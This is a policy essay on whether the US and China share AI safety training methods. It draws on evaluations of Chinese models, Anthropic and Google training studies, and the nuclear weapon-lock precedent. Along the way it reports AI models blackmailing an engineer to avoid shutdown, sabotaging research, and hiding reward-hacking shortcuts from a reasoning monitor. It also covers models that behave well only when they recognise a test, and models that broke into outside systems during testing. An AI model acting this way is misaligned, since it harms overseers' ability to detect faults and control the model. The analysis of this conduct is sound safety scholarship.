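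CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, and none worked. Attacks that an automated system tailored to the model eventually worked, but they took more attempts than against other open models and fewer than against closed American ones. GLM-5.2 also refused most of the openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, and jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. It did worse on biology, where it answered sensitive questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. It also never refused when CAISI asked it to work as an agent on ten tasks that involved turning a software flaw into a working attack.

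Kimi K3, which Moonshot released a month later, had a similar weakness. In a joint test by the British and American institutes (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026), its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop attacks or carry out offensive operations. This matters because the model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one attempt out of ten. The same attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

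These comparisons probably overstate the difference in safety training. CAISI tested the American models with their companies' filters in place, but it downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, without any filter that Z.ai may use for its customers. This fairly tests what a criminal could do with the downloaded model, but it is a less fair test of how well Z.ai trains its models.

### Missing knowledge, cost or choice

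Ignorance of the basic methods cannot explain much of the gap, because the papers are public and Chinese researchers improve on them. Sun and colleagues, for example, trained DeepSeek-R1 to check requests for danger. Chinese institutions also look for the most serious risks. According to *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 language models for seven kinds of extreme risk in July 2025. It found biological and chemical dangers in most of them and signs that several would deceive strategically. In September 2025, the Chinese authorities updated their AI safety framework, which now warns of weapons of mass destruction, AI that copies itself beyond human control, and misuse spreading through open models.

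Differences between Chinese companies support the same conclusion. If Z.ai could train a model to resist public hijacking attacks, the knowledge was available in China, and another Chinese company whose model is vulnerable to them has either not looked for that knowledge or not thought it worth the effort.

The cost of computation is also a poor explanation, since the refusal training that Huang and colleagues tested took ten minutes. The larger obstacles are that crude refusal training makes a model less accurate, customers leave when a model refuses harmless requests, and a company needs staff to build tests and find out what went wrong. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, which leaves little for a large safety department. A better method could reduce some of these obstacles, so publishing one might change what such a company does.

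The remaining factor is companies' choice, which regulators influence. Knight and Singer explain that Chinese companies have concentrated on "content security", or keeping models from producing politically sensitive material, because Beijing has historically prioritized it. NIST found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models. Some of this may come from the text the models learned from, but it is also consistent with Chinese companies training their models carefully for what the government checks. If so, persuading Chinese regulators to test whether models help with biological weapons as strictly as they test for political content would do more for safety than publishing another paper on refusals.

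With agents, even the leading developers learned only recently that their training had a gap. GLM-5.2 refused malicious questions in conversation but helped with attacks when it worked as an agent. That may have been deliberate, since people who defend computer systems also need to write attacks. But Anthropic found a similar gap in its own models and published an explanation only in May 2026, less than six weeks before Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which was too late to expect a competitor to have used it. The Chinese models of 2027 will be better evidence of whether publication changes what competitors do.

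### Which training carried over at Anthropic

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional scenarios, such as by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this behavior in Anthropic's Claude 4 models to a gap in the models' safety training. Nearly all of that training was ordinary chat, while the scenarios made the model an agent with tools. They think that without relevant training, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including from science fiction about AIs that turn on people.

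Researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 further on several kinds of examples and measured how often it then blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. Training data is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Added training examples | Amount | Misbehaviour in the scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI resists temptations much like those in the test | 30 million tokens | 15% |
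| The AI also reasons about its values | About 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of examples with such reasoning | About 85 million | 1% |
| An AI advises a person who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | 1% |

Training on ten thousand examples of correct behaviour in scenarios very close to the test barely helped, but examples in which the AI also explained its behaviour helped a great deal. Ordinary conversations worked equally well with a twenty-eighth of the data, although in these a human faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice.

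The advice examples also carried over better to other situations. The model trained on them behaved best overall on an older version of Anthropic's automated audit, which covers a much wider range of misconduct. Training on imitations of the test lowered the test score without reducing misconduct in separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes a problem harder to detect without doing much to solve it. For example, Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in unfamiliar situations it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had that training.

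Another approach was to train a model on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and on stories about admirable AIs. Neither mentioned blackmail, but together they cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. In experiments on a model from Anthropic's small Haiku class, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

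Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, is less optimistic. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts come from the same company within seven months, but they are compatible because Kutasov and colleagues tried many variants and describe the best ones. Their successes are therefore little evidence of how a typical method performs. They also do not expect these techniques to stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating.

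### From one developer to another

All of those experiments took place at Anthropic, on its models. Kutasov and colleagues warn that other organisations may find that undocumented details matter, or that their models respond differently.

Some of the documented details would be hard to copy. Claude drafted each answer in the advice examples, then rewrote it to fit the constitution better. Without the rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 percent instead of 1 percent. The method therefore needs a model that already gives good ethical advice, and more capable models are not always better at this. Anthropic used Sonnet 4 because the larger Opus 4 was more prone to the misconduct that the training was meant to remove. A Chinese company would have to use its own model or get around Anthropic's restrictions on access.

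Some of the safety may also depend on the character called Claude. In a test that tempted Sonnet 4 to sabotage cancer research, the model misbehaved much more when the scenario gave the AI some other name. A recipient would have to create its own character and write principles for it, and the choice of principles has large effects. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a statement of intended values before the usual alignment training. Two models given identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which statement the documents discussed. A recipient that wrote a different statement could therefore follow every step of a shared method and still produce a model that Anthropic would consider badly aligned.

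There are a few signs that methods work in other models. Hacker News commenter zozbot234 says that the researchers behind this last method also released trained versions of open models, including Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. However, the values were toy ones, and the method's inventors did the work themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents invented training methods against ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also reduced the faults on a benchmark the agents had not used, and in models up to 4.7 times as large as the one the agents had worked on.

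In that experiment, the agents did better than 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each, and each training run took about 30 minutes on a single chip. A laggard with a capable enough model may therefore be able to invent its own fixes for faults it can measure, even if the leader keeps its methods secret. The leader's advantage would then mostly be knowing about faults that nobody has a good test for.

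Researchers still need a trial in which one developer publishes a method and another applies it to its own model without the inventors' help. Independent testers would have to examine that model before and after, using tests that neither developer had seen. Giving some recipients only the paper, others the data as well, and others a visit from the inventors' engineers would help governments decide how much to share. No such trial appears to have been done with an American method in a Chinese model, or the reverse.

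It is hard to tell whether a developer has even adopted a shared method. Z.ai reported no results of its own on safeguards or resistance to hijacking, so when GLM-5.2 refuses a request, outsiders cannot tell whether the refusal comes from a published method, a private one or the choice of training data.

### Google's misapplied penalty

A recipient can also apply a good method wrongly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google, whose developers are among the most experienced in the world, did this. Models in training sometimes find shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly, and developers penalise them for it. In this run, Google accidentally also applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning, the notes it makes before it answers.

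The model learned to write less about shortcuts, and terms associated with them appeared 61 percent less often by the end of the run. Someone reading the notes might have mistaken this for success, because the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. A passage from the company's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), adds that signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 percent more common. If the number of shortcuts grew at the same rate, then for every 100 at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned.

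The run was small and did not lead to a product. In a comparable run without the error, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which helps identify the cause. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Others could make the same mistake. A paper might recommend penalising shortcuts without specifying which parts of the output the penalty should cover, because the inventors took that for granted. A recipient who applied the penalty to the wrong parts would see fewer admissions of cheating and conclude that the method worked. Google noticed its mistake because it compared the notes with the solutions. A state that wants its rival to use a method safely should therefore also share that comparison and how the error happened, neither of which would do much to improve the rival's capability.

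### False confidence

The leaders' own methods are incomplete. Besides the OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face, models from three other American companies entered real systems during tests in 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three.

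Although a human error during testing connected Claude to the internet, Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Kutasov and colleagues had written in May that Anthropic had been applying their techniques to every new model since Opus 4.5, so Mythos 5 had probably received the training that worked so well against blackmail. A rival that adopted the same training should not expect it to prevent this kind of incident.

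Test scores may not reveal the problem either. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored zero for misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests, largely because it recognised them as tests and behaved accordingly. When researchers adjusted its internal activity to weaken that recognition, the misalignment rate rose to about 8 percent. The true rate could be higher, because the recognition was only partly removed. A foreign developer that received the method and the tests, but no tools for looking inside the model, would have had no sign of this misalignment.

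With false confidence, unlike risk compensation, the developer does not knowingly accept more danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 percent of a developer's systems have a dangerous fault and that close monitoring catches three-quarters of the faults in time. One system in ten then causes an accident. The developer borrows a method that halves the number of faulty systems, but stops monitoring because the test scores are excellent. One system in five now causes an accident, twice the original rate. With continued monitoring, the rate would have fallen to one in twenty.

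Outside scrutiny can recover some of that loss. If outsiders caught half of the remaining faults, the accident rate in the example would return to one in ten. Outsiders are good at finding faults. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model.

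However, the contestants had finished models to attack, and a published training method does not include one. Chinese developers share finished models more openly. CAISI could download GLM-5.2 and test it without asking Z.ai, whereas a Chinese institute examining a closed American model would need the developer's permission to do more than send it prompts. This openness also lets anyone remove the models' safeguards.

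In the contest, attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the less robust ones, while attacks on weak models seldom worked on strong ones. A list of the attacks that beat the leading state's models might therefore be worth sharing, because a state that is behind could use it to find many of its own models' weaknesses. Publishing the list would also reveal those weaknesses to criminals, so it would be better to share it in confidence, with enough time for the recipient to repair its models.

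## Whether rival states share safety technology

States have occasionally helped their enemies with safety technology. The best-known example is the permissive action link, the code lock for nuclear weapons that the United States explained to the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. American officials later told China and Pakistan much less about these locks. Neither the American nor the Chinese government has announced sharing a method for training safer AI with the other.

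### The lock that the United States shared

American officials first wanted the locks for their own weapons. By 1960 the United States had stationed nuclear weapons across Europe. Members of Congress who visited a base in Germany found a single soldier with a rifle guarding aircraft loaded with American bombs. In June 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered locks for weapons assigned to NATO.

A permissive action link is a lock that interrupts a nuclear weapon's arming circuit until someone enters the right code, so a thief can't detonate the weapon without the code. Some later versions disable the weapon after a set number of wrong codes. With a six-digit code and ten attempts, a thief who guesses at random has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. A skilled thief would try to bypass the lock instead, so designers eventually buried it deep inside the weapon. This made the lock more secure but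 harder to explain to a foreigner without describing the weapon around it.

The Soviet Union received the idea and basic design of the locks, which its engineers could adapt to their own weapons. Some of this information became public in December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, when the Defense Department's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the locks in a speech at an arms control symposium in Michigan. The United States had a selfish reason to want locks on Soviet weapons, because a Soviet officer who fired one without permission could have started a war that killed millions of Americans. It gave up little by explaining the principle, since a thief who knows that a weapon has a lock still needs the code.

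It is hard to tell how much the information changed Soviet practice. Soviet leaders had their own reasons to keep nuclear weapons under tight central control and might have developed similar locks anyway.

### Why China and Pakistan received less

A January 2025 RAND commentary attributes the difference partly to earlier contact between experts. In its view, circumstances otherwise favoured sharing with China and Pakistan too.

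Jeffrey Ding's study *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) compares American dealings with the Soviet Union, China, Pakistan and Russia. Ding argues that whether states can share a safety technology depends largely on how complicated it is. A government can share the idea for a simple device in a speech or a short document. A complicated technology requires close cooperation, because experts haven't written down much of what they know. The United States and Russia managed this in the 1990s. Their weapons laboratories were already cooperating when the two governments agreed in 1994 to exchange technical information on the safety and security of warheads.

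American policymakers also worried about risk compensation in Pakistan. According to RAND, they feared that better control over launches would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at a higher state of readiness, which would raise the overall risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of an unauthorised detonation is 0.1 percent if a state stores its weapons in pieces, 2 percent if it keeps them assembled without locks, and 0.4 percent if it keeps them assembled with locks. Locks would then cut the danger by four-fifths for a state that already keeps its weapons assembled, but quadruple it for a state that assembles them only because it now has locks.

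Pakistani officials reportedly suspected that American-made locks would contain a hidden switch that let the United States turn off their weapons. An AI laboratory might similarly suspect a backdoor in a rival's training data. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was another obstacle, because it forbids the recognised nuclear powers from helping other states, including Pakistan, to make nuclear weapons. Lawyers could argue about whether a lock counts as help. The United States instead gave Pakistan equipment and training for guarding its weapons.

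China fits the explanation about contact less neatly. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recounts that the United States and China began to cooperate on nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear safety soon after the political opening of the early 1970s. Hecker, who once directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, remembers China as a latecomer "eager to learn". But experts who discuss nuclear power do not necessarily trust each other on nuclear weapons. The two countries' weapons laboratories started an exchange in the mid-1990s, which collapsed at the end of the decade amid accusations that China had stolen American warhead designs.

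Contact between rival states on safety takes years to build and is easy to lose. The United States and China opened a joint centre for nuclear security outside Beijing in 2016, but rivalry has since "derailed official engagement", according to NTI (2026), a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear risks. Experts from the two countries still meet unofficially, most recently at the centre in July 2026.

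Four cases are too few to show which condition matters most. The Soviet Union learned of the locks when they were simplest, so contact may have mattered less than RAND thinks. Russia in the 1990s is better evidence for the value of contact, because the technology was complicated and the exchange still happened. But Russia was much less of an enemy than the Soviet Union had been, which must have helped too.

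### Where a training method differs from a lock

One objection to the comparison is that a training method may make a model more capable, as human feedback did with GPT-3, whereas a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful. RAND describes less direct ways that safety work could help a competitor. A test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks could also be used to train it to do so. In a few cases, research into how models work internally has inspired changes to the basic building blocks of AI systems. These changes make the systems more efficient but no safer. Efficiency is especially useful to Chinese developers because American export controls limit their access to advanced chips.

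However, a lock can make a nuclear arsenal more usable even though it adds nothing to the explosion, so American officials worried about how sharing locks would affect Pakistan's readiness. Methods that make AI more reliable raise the same worry. RAND compares them to "seatbelts and brakes" that could help Chinese organisations drive faster. An army might adopt a system because it had become slightly safer, and the system might still be unreliable enough to start a crisis. The United States took the equivalent risk with the Soviet Union, which already had nuclear weapons aimed at American targets, but not with Pakistan. By the same reasoning, a safety method is safer to share with a rival that is already deploying dangerous AI than with one that would start only once it had the method.

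Nuclear weapons and AI also differ in who can decide to share safety technology. American law treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment someone thinks of it, so a weapons scientist needed the government's permission to explain how a weapon's lock worked. AI companies do most of the work on safety training and can usually publish a method without asking anyone. The nuclear precedent is therefore a better guide to confidential transfers between governments than to the spread of methods in general.

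How complicated a training method is to share depends on what the recipient needs. The basic procedure for training on human feedback can be explained in a paper, as the principle of the early locks could. But Anthropic's researchers warned that undocumented details of their newer training might matter at other companies. If the best methods come to depend on such details, governments that want to share them will need engineers who already know and trust each other.

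The non-technical subjects that RAND considers safer include each country's framework for managing AI risks, the "red lines" at which a system becomes too dangerous, and how to run a national safety institute. When RAND wrote this, China had no official counterpart to the American institute, but several Chinese organisations did similar work, and some of their senior staff had expressed concern about risks to the whole planet. Talks on these subjects would transfer few or no methods, but they might still be useful if the two sides later had something to share, because they would create the contact that was missing in the nuclear cases.

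### What the two governments agreed

Official contact between the United States and China on AI is recent. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to set up government talks, but gave few details. The American statement referred to improving AI safety, while the Chinese one was vaguer and listed AI alongside subjects such as counter-narcotics, according to a Carnegie Endowment commentary. The two governments held one round of these talks, in Geneva in May 2024. Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that November that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the talks lapsed. In May 2026, after President Donald Trump's visit to Beijing, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced that the governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The agreement did not commit either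 side to sharing anything.

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) cites a White House fact sheet on Xi's September visit to Washington, which said that the dialogue would meet by November and that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents. The fact sheet uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term, to mean AI in general. Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would tell the other. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but the summit brought no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

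None of these outcomes is a transfer of safety methods. The incident channel comes closest, because an accident report can reveal that a method has failed. An American official might use the channel to warn that a swarm of AI agents had escaped from its training environment. Chinese officials would probably want to know how the developer had changed its training afterwards, since their own companies might have the same problem. If the Americans were willing to answer, the channel could become a way to share methods.

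The day after the White House published the fact sheet, Trump told reporters that the United States should not cooperate with China on AI, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said. Three days later, he added that working with Xi on governing AI would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese competitors, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*.

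Trump was speaking about cooperation in general and did not mention training methods. His reasoning applies to a method that adds to the American lead, but it is much weaker for one that only makes accidents rarer, unless nobody expects serious accidents. Trump may not expect them, since he has called the fear that AI threatens humanity a "hoax". The American public is more worried. In a September poll reported by KSL, 73 percent of respondents were concerned that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society.

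Xi took the opposite position in Washington. He said that China and the United States had even more reasons to cooperate on AI than to compete, and should use their respective strengths "rather than guard against each other", according to Xinhua's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026). He also wanted both countries to keep AI under human control. This position is easier for China to take because it is behind in AI and would probably receive more useful methods than it gave away. Xi's position would be more convincing if China offered something of its own, such as its experience with incident reporting.

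### Rules for American companies and soldiers

On 29 September, Trump signed a voluntary accord with the leaders of American technology companies. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the other signatories as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose xAI is now part of SpaceX. Each company promised to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check whether they work, and have a board committee review the auditor's reports. The accord also covers protection against unintended access to systems, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

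These steps do not require the companies to share training methods with each other or with China. Some knowledge might still spread if one firm audited several companies, because its staff would learn which controls work best, though they would presumably owe each client confidentiality. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text says that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. A law could require companies to tell a regulator about their safety methods, and the government could then share that information if a later president wanted to.

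When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The one concrete result concerned military AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that both presidents wanted humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how this will work.

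The understanding Bessent described concerns how armies should behave and involves no exchange of methods. Yet it and the Lima agreement on nuclear weapons come closer to the nuclear precedent than anything else the two governments have agreed on AI. In both cases, each side fears that the other's weapons will go off without a decision by its leaders. The remedy could be similar too. Engineers could build a lock into a weapon system so that the AI can recommend an attack but cannot start one until an officer enters a code. The lock would sit outside the model and would not make it more capable. One government could probably explain the principle to the other without revealing much about its weapons.

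A lock of this kind would not stop an AI system from breaking into outside computers during training, so it could not replace safety training. It might also give generals the confidence to use AI more widely. But governments choosing a first AI safety technology to share would probably find a lock easier to share than a training method.

### What each government says it fears

American officials mostly talk about theft and losing their lead. In a White House memo, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). After Shenzhen, Bessent said a technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned in September that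 heavy regulation would mean losing the race to China.

Bessent's complaint could be an argument for sharing. If people use Chinese models for cyberattacks because those models refuse too little, better refusal training in China would protect Americans. But if the Chinese government is behind the attacks, it doesn't want its models to refuse, and sharing a method would be useless. A lead in capability helps defend against both kinds of attack, so it is understandable that Bessent would rather rely on that than on Chinese cooperation.

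Chinese officials talk more about exclusion. In May 2026 the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, warned against an "AI Iron Curtain" and called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation with the United States (Tian, 2026, *World does not want 'AI Iron Curtain', China's Communist Party mouthpiece says*). The fear has some basis, since three days before the Shenzhen meeting the US Commerce Department again tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, this time including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres.

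These fears make safety methods awkward to trade. An American official who fears theft sees a request for methods as another attempt to get American technology. A Chinese official who fears exclusion may see an offer of safety methods without chips as an attempt to make China's AI more cautious while keeping it weak. In the 1960s, both superpowers already had nuclear weapons, so neither could see a weapon lock as a substitute for the weapon itself.

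### Export rules favour publication

Governments also affect sharing through export controls, which cover knowledge as well as goods. The main American rules, the Export Administration Regulations, do not apply to published information. A method counts as published once the public can get it without restrictions, for example from a journal, an open conference or a website. The rules also exempt fundamental research that the researchers are free to publish and intend to publish.

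A confidential transfer has no such exemption. If a method counts as technology for an item on the Commerce Control List, an American company may need a licence to send it to China. It may also need one to explain the method to a Chinese citizen working in the United States on a temporary visa, because the rules treat that conversation as an export. Whether the rules cover a particular safety method depends on which listed item it helps to develop or use. Many methods are probably not covered, but a company would need a lawyer to find out whether its own method is.

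The Biden administration made the same distinction in January 2025, when it issued controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models. The rule exempted weights that a developer had published. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

China's draft controls of October 2026 likewise exempt what is already public. Safety training methods are not an obvious target, but a method designed for a listed kind of model or agent might fall under the controls until someone published it. Until then, a Chinese university might need permission to show the method to an American partner in confidence, though foreigners could freely use anything the university had published.

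The rules in both countries therefore make it easiest to share with everyone at once, which is nearly the opposite of what advocates of selective sharing want. A developer that finds a serious flaw in a common method can legally publish a description of the flaw and the remedy, which would also help criminals, but it may need a licence to warn a Chinese competitor privately. Governments that want selective sharing could create a standard licence for safety information, with a list of approved recipients. The incident channel would suit the most urgent warnings, because the governments would send them themselves.

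### What developers share with each other

Developers in the two countries also do most of their sharing through publication. Besides the methods already described, OpenAI and Anthropic have published the long documents that describe how their models should behave, and waived copyright so that anyone can reuse them. The two companies do not release the weights of their best models, whereas Chinese companies often release theirs.

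Sharing methods through publication required neither trust between governments nor the personal contact that RAND and Ding consider important, because a reader can often test a published idea without the inventor's help. But companies don't publish what they consider too valuable or too embarrassing, so outsiders can't tell how much better the private methods are.

Direct exchanges are rarer and have involved testing more than training. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of questions in one factual accuracy test, while its own reasoning models answered more often but made more things up. Anthropic found two of OpenAI's general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, more willing than Claude to help with harmful requests. Each company learned about weaknesses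 it might have missed, and neither had to reveal how it trained its models.

Around the same time, Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude, accusing OpenAI of breaking Anthropic's ban on using Claude to build competing products. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said this was unrelated to the joint tests. Still, the dispute shows why a company might hesitate to give a competitor more access than it gives its customers.

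OpenAI and Anthropic tried to go further in 2026. They came close to an agreement before that summer's cybersecurity incidents, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. A Chinese summary of that article, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, says that under a legally binding contract, each company would have looked for flaws and potential dangers in the other's models. Each would have had access only to models already on sale, through the ordinary programming interface, and would have promised not to keep the other's data.

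These terms are cautious. They would have let each company find faults in the other's products, but not in unreleased models, which may be more dangerous. They also left out training methods, so a company that found a fault would not have learned why its competitor's training had failed to prevent it. A similar deal with a Chinese company would probably be difficult, since two American companies that both say they want cooperation on safety needed lawyers to negotiate even this much.

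The incidents seem to have made American companies more willing to cooperate. In September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on steps to address AI safety problems (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the work had been going on for several weeks (Kitson, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, 2026). Serious accidents may have the same effect on governments. The Cuban missile crisis came two months before McNaughton's speech, and by the following summer the superpowers had agreed to set up their hotline.

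A test exchange between an American and a Chinese company would be lopsided. American testers can already download many of the best Chinese models, while OpenAI and Anthropic restrict access to theirs in China. The 2026 plan would give Chinese testers access they now lack, without exposing any weights or unreleased models. The promise not to keep data would be the difficult part. Huang and colleagues drastically changed a model's behaviour with only 1,000 examples, so even a small collection of saved answers could be valuable to a competitor. An American court could punish OpenAI or Anthropic for breaking the promise, but it would have much less power over a company in Beijing.
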